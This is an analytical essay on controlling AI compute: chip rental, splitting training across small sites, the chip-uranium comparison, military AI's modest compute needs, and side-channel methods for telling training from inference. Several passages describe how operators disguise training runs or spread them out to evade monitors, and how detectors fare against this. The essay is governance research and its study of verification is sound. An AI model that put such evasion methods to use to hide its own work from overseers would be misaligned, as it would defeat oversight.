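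Compute can still be withheld when it is rented, because the provider can cut off a customer at any moment, which nobody can do with a chip that has been sold and shipped. But the provider has to know who the customer is, and Tan points out that a renter can hide behind a shell company, disguise its location, or split a large job among several providers so that none of them sees its full size.

The US government also had reasons not to restrict Chinese companies' rental of computing hardware. Rental keeps those companies dependent on American technology, and the United States can later threaten to cut off their access. It might also let US intelligence agencies learn what the companies are doing, at least where American providers run the machines.

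EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) describes a rule that BIS, the US export-control agency, issued on 16 November 2026, meant to stop restricted users from getting round the chip controls by renting capacity overseas. But Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reported in December that the Commerce Department, under both Biden and Trump, had been letting Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in data centres inside the United States.

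### Splitting a training run between sites

Large AI data centres are easy to find from their power and cooling equipment. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. They say an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, but they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way. A more promising way to hide a training run would be to do it without a large site.

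The 7,700 chips in the example would draw about 10 megawatts if they were H100s. If they were split evenly among 20 buildings, each building would hold 385 chips and draw about half a megawatt, which would not stand out in an ordinary business district.

The difficulty is communication between sites. In the usual method, each site works on different data, and all the sites have to combine their results every time the model's weights are updated. At two bytes per weight, the results for 200 billion weights take up 400 gigabytes. If the run makes a million updates in 90 days, or one every 7.8 seconds, each site has to send and receive about 410 gigabits per second continuously. A large technology company can arrange that between its main campuses, and in 2023 Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres. Connections that fast would make twenty anonymous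 buildings conspicuous.

Newer methods need much less communication. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published one called DiLoCo, in which each site makes hundreds of updates on its own before the sites combine their results. If the sites in the example combined results once every 500 updates, the traffic would fall to about 0.8 gigabits per second, which an ordinary business line can carry. DiLoCo's first tests used small models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, with machines on three continents. By the formula, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, a four-hundredth of the compute in the example, so it does not prove that a developer could train a leading model this way.

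Training a model by rewarding it for success at tasks is easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because many copies of the model can attempt the tasks separately and send back only the results. Developers now do more of this kind of training than they did when Sastry and colleagues wrote, so the share of AI work that needs one enormous site is probably shrinking.

A developer can hide its sites by spreading its chips across small buildings, but it still has to get 7,700 chips, and an authority with good sales records could notice the total without finding a site. This works only for chips sold openly by someone outside the country. A state that used smuggled or domestically made chips in small buildings would escape both the search for sites and the check of sales records.

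It could not do so at the largest scale. Colossus 2, at 1,246 megawatts, would fill about 2,500 half-megawatt buildings, and running and connecting them would make the secret hard to keep. The biggest AI projects can therefore be detected reliably, but a project the size of the example, which was near the frontier only a few years ago, might not be.

### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium. Mills process uranium ore into a powder called yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. Similarly, factories turn silicon into chips, and a data centre uses the chips to turn data into a model. In both cases, a product with peaceful and dangerous uses depends on a physical input that is expensive and difficult to make.

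They find this encouraging, because governments have tracked nuclear material for decades with careful accounts, serial numbers, seals, inspections and satellite pictures. They draw on Mauricio Baker's 2023 report on the lessons of nuclear arms control to suggest that similar methods could follow chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips even have an advantage, because fewer companies make them. Each type of equipment that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some parts of the chip supply chain have only one.

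The comparison between chips and uranium is inexact, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, because training does not turn the chip into anything else. A chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium, except that it processes data, which nobody can weigh.

Chips are also far more numerous than anything nuclear inspectors track, and ordinary businesses buy and sell them. Nvidia alone will make nearly six million in 2026. Chips give off no radiation, so ports cannot screen containers for them as they can for uranium. A few in a suitcase look like any other electronics.

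Inspectors can tolerate more losses when tracking chips than when tracking nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb, so losing track of one small consignment could be a disaster. A few hundred missing chips would not be enough to train a leading model.

Enriched uranium stays usable far longer than an AI chip stays competitive, which is only a few years. Nvidia claims that Rubin, its newest design, does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, the previous generation. This rapid turnover strengthens a sales ban in one respect, because a state that smuggled 100,000 chips in 2024 has to keep smuggling to hold its position relative to others. But the authority also has to keep updating its list of restricted chips, and it mostly gains time. Old chips keep working, and as training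 methods improve, they can produce models that once required better chips.

The most serious difference from nuclear weapons is that an AI model can be copied once the expensive work of training it is done, a problem nuclear controls have never had to address. Someone who knows how to design a bomb still needs the material for it. Once a model's weights are published, anyone with enough chips to run the model has the finished product, and running it takes far fewer chips than training did.

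Uranium's enrichment level also gives some evidence of its purpose. Most power reactors run on fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90%, and an inspector with a sample can measure the difference. No comparable measurement exists for a chip. In the Shao case, prosecutors suspect a military connection because of who the customers were, which they learned by investigating people and companies.

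The four premises hold up reasonably well as claims about whether compute can be controlled. Authorities can find most large stocks of AI chips, estimate their computing power to within a factor of a few, and deny a rival a large part of what it would otherwise buy, although smuggling, rental and domestic production weaken the effect. None of the premises helps distinguish civilian from military use, because even a complete register of AI chips would not show which were forecasting the weather and which were planning an air campaign.

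## How far military AI depends on large amounts of compute

Withholding chips weakens a rival's armed forces only if those forces need more chips than the rival can make, smuggle or rent. Many military uses of AI need very few. Hickey observed in 2024 that armed forces mostly used older kinds of machine learning, which need much less compute than foundation models. He expected even the foundation models they adopted later to run on chips from older production lines. He thought military research and processing intelligence data might be exceptions.

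Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports what he said about small models better than what he said about older chips.

### Drones and image analysis

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian military has widely deployed models with only millions of weights. These models are about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer that is small enough for a drone and has about a fourteenth of the processing power of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip.

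Russia also uses the Jetson Orin, a small computer made by Nvidia. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that carries one and can search for targets by itself. Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia in 2022, but parts this small are easy to resell.

Hickey was right about the size of such models but not quite right about the chips. The Orin is made with an 8-nanometre process, and smaller numbers mean more advanced processes. The best data-centre chips are more advanced still, but the Orin is well past the 16-nanometre threshold Hickey cites from US export controls.

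Training a small detector takes little compute. The xBD team's model for finding buildings took about 1,340 processor-hours to train. Even if each processor sustained 10¹³ operations per second, a high figure for 2019, the total would be about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one two-millionth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that US rules have most often used to identify the largest training runs.

Running a detector over satellite pictures also takes little compute. A typical mid-sized detector performs about 10¹¹ operations on a picture 640 pixels square. At one metre per pixel, about 370 million such pictures would cover all the land on Earth, so checking them all takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 could do that in roughly a day. An army is more likely to run short of recent pictures or labelled examples than of chips.

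Gupta and Reddie give the example of Zhousidun, a dataset from China for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The dataset is evidence of interest in such a model, but it doesn't show that anyone has put one into service.

### Language models and weapons research

Language models take far more compute to train, but a military user can often fine-tune a model that someone else has already trained. Meta trained LLaMA-13B, the model behind the Chinese military chatbot ChatBIT, on about a trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 8 × 10²² FLOP. If ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogue records averaged 500 tokens each, one pass of fine-tuning took about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than three hours on one H100.

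Stronger open models are also available. In 2025 researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a planning system built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. That result shows that the system is fast, but not that its assessments were good.

DeepSeek's best-known model, R1, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can now download R1 and run it on one server with eight H200 GPUs.

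Armed forces also want the newest models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies' leading models run on modern data-centre chips, which is the opposite of what Hickey expected.

The amount of work matters as much as the choice of model. Suppose an intelligence service wants a model to read 10 million intercepted messages a day, using 2,000 tokens for each. A model that uses 200 billion weights per token performs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each one:

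1. The service processes 2 × 10¹⁰ tokens a day, which takes 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.
2. An H100 at 10% utilisation, a cautious figure for this kind of work, performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 930 chips.

If the model reasoned at length and used ten times as many tokens, the service would need about 9,300 chips. That is a large order for one agency, but the chips would provide only about 1% of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

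Weapons research varies more in how much compute it needs. Gupta and Reddie cite an experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to design thousands of potentially lethal compounds in less than six hours on their company's own server. Someone would still have had to make and test the compounds, and more chips would not have helped much with that.

Research by AI agents needs much more compute, since running thousands of agents takes thousands of chips. A single cyberattack using Kimi K3.1 Pro can take little compute, but an agency searching for flaws in all the software that a rival depends on would need a great many runs.

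| Military use | Compute to train the model | Chips to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition on a drone | Around 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, judging by xBD | One small computer per drone |
| Satellite image analysis | About the same | A few data-centre chips |
| Specialised chatbot, such as ChatBIT | 8 × 10²² FLOP, already spent by Meta | One data-centre chip |
| Planning with a strong open model | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, already spent by DeepSeek | One server or more |
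| Reading messages on a national scale | Little, if the service uses an open model | Hundreds to thousands |
| Research or hacking by many agents | Little with an open model; often 10²⁵ FLOP or more for the newest abilities | Thousands or more |

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They then related each model's score, C, to its training compute, F:

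C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, since those models share their methods and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

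At that rate, a result that first took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold a year, which gives a slower decline:

| Years after the first run | FLOP needed at 3× a year | FLOP needed at 6× a year | H100s for a 90-day run at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
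| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and their estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. At the fiftyfold rate, 13 chips would be enough after two years, which is hard to believe. They were suspicious of the data from LLaMA 3.1, which produced the highest estimates.

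They also assumed that better methods help small and large runs equally, which is probably wrong. In experiments described in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as the older LSTM design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but about a twenty-eighth in runs of 10¹⁷. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that efficiency improved 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700, and all other changes account for a factor of 2.6.

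A state limited to small training runs would therefore gain less than sixfold a year from the same methods. Small models for drones probably gain less too, but they need so little compute that the smaller gain hardly matters.

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the old thresholds are already too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available when they came out. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years to better algorithms.

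His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some highly capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic supported that threshold as a starting point in a Californian AI law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. By the sixfold estimate, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress.

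The word "most" allows for some larger runs. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's figures, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶, the highest estimate for any model. But McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated Claude's training compute, and they may have done the same for other companies' models.

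backslashN worries that these figures undermine agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since a secret project could manage with a smaller one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had drawn the practical conclusion in 2025: the monitors must either keep adding smaller clusters or cover a large share of all compute from the start. At sixfold a year, an inspectorate that began with clusters of 32,000 H100s would have to watch clusters of 900 two years later. Many universities and ordinary companies would then come under inspection.

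### Distillation, open weights and inference

Distillation lets a developer skip much of the work that a training limit is meant to prevent. The developer writes a large set of questions, collects a stronger model's answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers often include worked reasoning, so the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result.

Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 5,000 tokens each and uses them to train an open model with 30 billion weights. By the formula, that takes 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute in a 10²⁶ FLOP run. One H100 could do it in 26 days, or 26 H100s could do it in one day.

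The new model will usually be worse than the one it learned from, especially on subjects the questions did not cover. The developer also needs access to the stronger model, whose owner can refuse dangerous requests or close suspicious accounts. But Khlaaf and colleagues point out that keeping a model's weights secret is not enough to prevent copying, because a model can be copied through its answers without access to the weights.

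Distillation also makes training compute a misleading measure of ability, because the new model's total leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for this reason.

A military developer can save even more compute by starting from a model with open weights. It then only has to fine-tune the model, which it can do with a few chips, so a limit on its training compute restricts only the fine-tuning.

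Both shortcuts work only if someone has already trained a strong model. A country under a chip ban can therefore partly get around it whenever developers elsewhere publish their models or sell access to them. A worldwide limit on large training runs would be harder to get around, because there would be fewer strong models to copy.

A developer can also improve results after pre-training. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text at the end of pre-training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards success at tasks. OpenAI's o3 likewise scored 149 against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the better pre-training result. Reinforcement learning also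 uses compute, but a rule that counts only pre-training compute would miss it.

A user can also make up for a weaker model by using more compute at inference, either letting the model reason for longer or having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

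Using more compute to generate many answers works well when a computer can check them. If a model writes 50 programs to attack a server, a hacking team can test each one and discard those that fail to get in. A general who receives 50 invasion plans has no such test, and having the model write more will not show which is best.

### The "LLM mirage"

The title of Gupta and Reddie's paper refers to the belief that AI becomes more dangerous to national security as more compute is used to train large language models. They trace the belief to research showing that models improve predictably with scale. Officials also had a practical reason to adopt it, since they already knew how to count and license chips.

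They argue that the compute threshold has replaced the question of which uses are dangerous. President Biden's 2023 order on AI expressed concern about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it required companies to report a model if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, rather than if tests showed that it could help with such an attack. Khlaaf and colleagues made a similar objection in 2024, when almost no model had passed the threshold. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but neither threshold would have covered a small targeting model.

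Gupta and Reddie also blame the missing definition for how quickly Washington gave up its own controls. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule because the rule burdened industry and damaged diplomacy. That December the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy H200s, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. Nobody had to show that the sales were safe, because the rules had never specified the harm they were meant to prevent.

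One proposal would define "weaponization" by what people do with an AI system or by what it can already do. A system would count as weaponized if it could cause harm, give one side a decisive advantage in a conflict, or substantially help with either. Independent testers would measure, for example, whether a model can write working attacks on software or recognise targets in poor images. They would also test new chips before export, and the Commerce Department would tighten its limits if the tests showed that less powerful hardware was enough for a dangerous task.

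These tests could detect a targeting model too small for a compute threshold to catch, but they would not show whether its owner was civilian or military.

Easy fine-tuning also weakens the definition. Gupta and Reddie would exclude a crop-monitoring model if it needed substantial retraining before it could find military targets. But a state with labelled pictures of missile launchers could do that retraining in about a week, so the exclusion would do little to reassure a rival.

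Some of their evidence against compute controls is weaker than the drone example. They note that Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that export rules allowed. But DeepSeek still used about 2,000 Nvidia chips to pre-train the model R1 is built on. The rules allowed chips that were good enough, which is a reason to change the limit but doesn't show that compute was unimportant.

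Khlaaf and colleagues go further and say that compute thresholds "falsely correlate" compute with capability. Ho and colleagues' results contradict that claim for general models, whose scores rise roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase brings a similar gain. The correlation is little help in judging the danger of a narrow model, which depends mostly on the task the model was built for.

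### What large amounts of compute still provide

Defenders of compute controls, including Sastry and colleagues, reply that new abilities tend to appear first in the projects with the most resources. If so, a chip ban can delay a rival even though it can't stop the rival for ever. The length of the delay depends on how much less compute the rival has, R, and on how fast the compute requirement falls each year, g:

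delay in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

A state with a tenth of the leader's compute would match today's best model after about 15 months if the compute needed to build such a model falls sixfold a year, or 25 months if it falls threefold. This assumes the state learns the leader's methods immediately, but companies keep many of them secret. Open weights and distillation can shorten the delay, and Kimi caught up with Mythos at hacking within months.

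Kaplan, whose figures the critics can use, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending fits that view. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million hours of H100 time at 40% utilisation, which would cost roughly $280 million at $4 an hour, so most of the spending must have gone on other things, such as serving customers and testing new ideas.

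Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how those tests contribute to progress:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

According to this model, a laboratory that lost 90% of its research compute but kept all its researchers would progress at about 35% of its former speed. The exponents are assumptions, so the exact percentage means little. But the constraint it describes is real, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and so do AI agents that write research code.

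A limit on the total number of chips would restrict this research, but a limit on the size of one training run would not, because a laboratory can divide its chips among hundreds of small experiments. Anthropic's figures are therefore a stronger argument against a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP than against restricting chip sales.

The critics' argument applies to drones, satellite image analysis, and chatbots or planning tools that can run on an existing open model. No practical limit on data-centre chips would stop a state from getting these. Armies already use some of these systems in combat, and Gupta and Reddie expect cheap weapons of this kind to matter most, because a drone costing thousands of dollars can destroy equipment worth millions.

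The case for controls is stronger for work that needs the newest abilities or a very large number of models running at once. Examples are hunting for unknown flaws in software, reading a whole country's communications with a model that reasons at length, and running thousands of research agents. A shortage of chips could limit how much of this work a rival does, unless its armed forces get priority for the chips it has.

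How much a delay matters also depends on the use. A hacking unit that goes fifteen months without the best model could miss its chance if defenders first repair the flaws it would have exploited. The same delay would matter much less to a missile programme that expects to spend ten years on design and flight tests.

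## Telling climate modelling from military planning on the same computer

Many military jobs need so few chips that an army could run them in a small part of a civilian data centre. An observer trying to find such a job has to examine what the machines are calculating as well as the building. Hickey's example of compute that could serve either climate modelling or military planning is a good test of his four questions: where is the compute, is it running AI, is it training or inference, and is the purpose civilian or military?

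Instruments can now go a long way towards answering the second and third questions, but the answers are little help with the fourth.

### Five jobs on one cluster

"Military planning" could mean several kinds of calculation. Suppose a national laboratory runs five jobs in turn on the same cluster:

- A physics-based climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and solves the equations of heat and fluid motion in each, one short time step after another.
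- A nuclear-weapon simulation does the same for shock waves and radiation inside a warhead. The United States has relied on such simulations since its last explosive test in 1992.
- An AI weather model predicts the next state of the atmosphere from patterns it has learned in past weather, without solving the equations.
- A language model plays the commanders in a series of war games.
- The same language model plans deliveries for a retailer.

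| Job | Number format | Traffic between chips | Memory | Duration | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate model | Mostly 64-bit, some 32-bit | Neighbouring cells swap values at every step | Rewritten at every step | Weeks or months | High, with a rhythm from the time steps |
| Weapon simulation | Mostly 64-bit | Similar | Similar | Hours to months | Similar |
| AI weather model | 16- or 32-bit | Little or none | Small, with fixed weights | About a minute per forecast | Short bursts |
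| War games | 16-bit or lower | Heavy inside a server, light between servers | Large, with fixed weights | Seconds or minutes per answer | Irregular |
| Logistics | Same as war games | Same | Same | Same | Same |

These are typical patterns, and programmers can change most of them. The European weather centre, for example, switched its main physics-based forecasts from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers in 2021 to save time.

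A 2023 run on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, illustrates the scale of climate modelling. A US team ran an atmospheric model with cells 3.25 kilometres across and simulated 1.26 years of weather per day of computing, so a 40-year simulation would take about a month. With 128 layers of air, the model has roughly 6 billion cells. One 64-bit number per cell takes up about 50 gigabytes, so 40 quantities such as wind, temperature and moisture would fill 2 terabytes.

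The way the contents of memory change separates climate modelling from war games run on a language model. A climate model overwrites most of its numbers at every step, while a language model that is only answering questions doesn't change its weights. The amount of memory in use can't distinguish them, because a trillion-weight language model takes up about as much as a climate model.

Google DeepMind's AI weather model GraphCast, published in 2023, is far smaller, with about 37 million weights. Training took four weeks on 32 chips, and the trained model can produce a ten-day forecast on one chip in under a minute.

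Weapons programs are secret, so outsiders know their computing signatures only indirectly. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs warheads, has published a small program called LULESH that imitates the computing pattern of a shock-wave simulation. Like a climate model, it updates a grid of cells and exchanges values at the edges.

### Where the compute is

An observer can find a large data centre from its power and cooling equipment, but the computing job they are looking for may move to another site. After Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, Amazon urged customers to back up their data in other regions, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Customers can move a military planning system to another continent in the same way as a banking service.

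Finding the building therefore gives an observer somewhere to put instruments, but it does not show where any particular job is running, especially when the owner rents out the machines.

### Whether the computer is running AI

The number format a program uses is a useful clue to what kind of program it is, because AI programs can run on less precise arithmetic than most physics programs need. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what cloud companies could monitor for regulators, lists low precision as a way to tell AI from most scientific computing. It also lists the number of AI chips a customer requests and how the customer wants them connected, which strongly suggest the kind of job before it starts.

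Chip designs increasingly reflect the same difference. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second in its ordinary circuits, while the newer B300, built for AI, can perform just over 1 trillion. The B300 is therefore poorly suited to simulating either the climate or warheads, although programmers can combine many low-precision operations to imitate a 64-bit one.

Researchers have also tried to identify individual programs. Much of this work took place at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, whose staff wanted to catch people misusing its supercomputers:

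- Sean Whalen, Sean Peisert and Matt Bishop used records of which processors sent messages to which. They reported in 2013 that these patterns could separate 29 scientific programs.
- Orianna DeMasi, Taghrid Samak and David Bailey used performance logs from real users' jobs, also in 2013. They named the right program more than 93% of the time. Accuracy rose above 97% when they let the method answer "other" for a program it did not recognise.
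- Bogdan Copos and Peisert measured the power of a rack of machines in 2020. They could tell whether particular programs were running with up to 95% precision and recall, meaning few false alarms and few misses.

In 2022, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* gave other researchers labelled monitoring records from a university cluster to practise on. Its purpose was to make more efficient use of the machines.

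These methods compare a running job with recorded examples. An inspector who has recorded a country's climate model can recognise it when it runs again, but is unlikely to have a recording of the country's warhead simulation. The methods could at best label that simulation "other", as they would a new model of ocean currents or a car maker's crash test. The studies also had an easier task than an inspector would. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, points out that earlier work on power signatures in supercomputers assumed an operator who was not trying to hide anything.

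Knowing whether each of the five jobs uses AI does not show which are civilian and which are military. The climate model and the weapon simulation are both physics simulations, and the war games and the deliveries both use AI.

### Training or inference

The third question has received the most attention because proposed AI agreements would limit large training runs. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed reliably classifying disguised workloads as an unsolved problem. Several experiments in 2026 made progress on it.

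For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained or ran 17 open language models, or was in one of 25 other states, including idle. A classifier first separated AI from other work, then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on language models whose traces had not been used to build it.

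Training has a different pattern of power use from inference because each training cycle ends with an update to the weights, a step that inference lacks. The speed of moving data in and out of memory limits this update, so the chip briefly draws less power.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four different ways and recorded 680 more traces. A classifier trained only on undisguised traces missed many of them. They then also trained it on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, holding out a different disguise each time. It detected at least 99% of the traces for three disguises, but only between 48% and 88% for the hardest one. Adding a check for the dip in power during the update raised detection of that disguise to at least 98%.

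Disguise also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator would need more chips or more time to finish the same run.

Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tested a cheaper source of evidence, chips' own readings of their power, temperature and activity. According to Kimpson, their method reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip but detected only 43% of training when it was disguised in the way hardest to detect. These readings come through the operator's own software, so a dishonest operator could send false ones. An external sensor avoids that problem, but the inspector needs physical access to the machines.

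Two other clues, number format and changes to the weights in memory, have been less useful so far. Number format separates AI from physics better than it separates training from inference, because developers now train large models with low-precision numbers too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers changes to the weights more promising, and in 2025 estimated that a working monitor was less than three years away. Hickey also expects observers to be able to tell chips designed for inference from chips designed for training. None of these methods would separate the war games from the deliveries, because both are inference.

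### Listening to a whole building

Putting a sensor on every chip in a large data centre would take hundreds of thousands of sensors. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter on the building's power supply would be enough.

A large training run has a rhythm. The chips calculate at high power and then draw less while they exchange results, typically about once a second. The method cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame j and frequency k, it measures how far the signal stands above the usual level in that frame, on a logarithmic scale. Call this L(k, j). It then finds the path from frame to frame that gives the highest score:

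V = (1/36) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

The first sum is large when a strong rhythm persists. The second subtracts a penalty each time the path changes frequency, counted in steps of a sixteenth of a cycle per second. The path must be able to change frequency because a real run speeds up and slows down as chips heat up or network links become congested. Random noise rarely produces a strong path that also changes slowly. In the main tests, a score above about 0.91 counted as training. One example of ordinary inference scored 0.73.

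The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised a false alarm for 1% of inference when the meter took at least two readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises, and only an extreme version of one defeated the method on five-minute recordings, hiding training in up to 73% of them. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, the disguised training needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

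All the power readings came from a simulation, so the figures are predictions about real buildings. Kimpson and colleagues also did not test a battery or other energy store large enough to erase the signal by smoothing out the building's demand.

A climate model might set off this detector. The Frontier run simulated about 460 seconds of weather for every second of real time. If a model at that speed recalculated the effect of sunlight every five simulated minutes, the extra work would recur about 1.5 times a second. Kimpson and colleagues search for rhythms that repeat 0.3 to 1.7 times a second, and they warn that other work with a similar cycle can trigger the alarm. Their false-alarm rate applies to a building that is supposed to be doing inference, so an inspector at a climate centre would have to measure a new one.

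### Checking work against a declaration

Inspectors do not need examples of forbidden work if they ask the operator to declare what the machines will do. They record the declared jobs and later look for anything that does not match. Kimpson tested this on one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings and a small language model with 168 million weights.

Kimpson built the check without any examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

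The method depends on the quality of the first recording. When Kimpson left out one kind of permitted work, the check flagged all of it as suspicious. That would be a serious problem at a research laboratory, where scientists write new programs and revise old ones every week. An operator could also spoil the check by secretly training a model while the inspector made the recording. The monitor could then miss later training without raising false alarms, so the inspector has to control what runs during the recording.

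Such a check could show that a laboratory was running the climate model it had declared rather than a language model. It could probably also detect a weapon simulation if its power pattern differed enough from the climate model's, but Kimpson did not test whether the check can tell two physics programs apart. The check could not show who would use the climate model's results.

### One program, two purposes

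The two language-model jobs are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose the laboratory runs 10,000 war games of 50 turns each, and the model processes 2,000 tokens per turn. The retailer asks for plans for 250,000 shipments, at 4,000 tokens each. Each job uses a billion tokens. With a model that uses 200 billion weights per token, each takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 46 days on one H100 at 10% utilisation.

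When a language model plans deliveries or runs war games, the chip performs the same operations on the same weights, and only the text differs. War games might have longer prompts, which would change the chip's pattern of power use slightly, but a law firm's long contracts would have the same effect.

An inspector could answer the fourth question by reading the prompts, possibly without the operator's logs. Gargiulo and Kulp mention research in which attackers reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a model each token had activated. An inspector who used this method to find a general's war game could also read the text of every civilian user of the machine, such as a patient's questions to a doctor.

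Civilian and military forecasters can use the same weather program. The UK's Met Office uses the Unified Model for both daily forecasts and climate research, and the US Air Force built its own global forecasting system on it. An inspector who identified the Unified Model on a computer would still not know who was running it or why.

A single forecast of strong winds over the South China Sea is useful to fishing crews, container ships and a navy planning a landing. If the forecast is published, the navy does not have to run the model itself. The computer's owner may then have no military purpose, and nothing about the computer would change when the navy started using the forecast.

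### Twin computers at Livermore

Two supercomputers at Livermore have the same chips and the same kind of network but do different work. El Capitan, among the fastest computers in the world, runs classified simulations of the US nuclear stockpile. It has more than 44,000 AMD chips that each combine a general processor with a graphics processor. Tuolumne is about a tenth of the size and is used for unclassified research on subjects such as climate, earthquakes and new drugs.

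El Capitan has done both civilian and military work. Scientists used it for open research until the laboratory moved it to classified use in 2025. One team worked on a warning system for tsunamis off the Pacific coast of North America and won a leading prize in supercomputing. To make the switch, the laboratory connected the machine to a different network and limited access to people with security clearances, but did not need to replace the chips.

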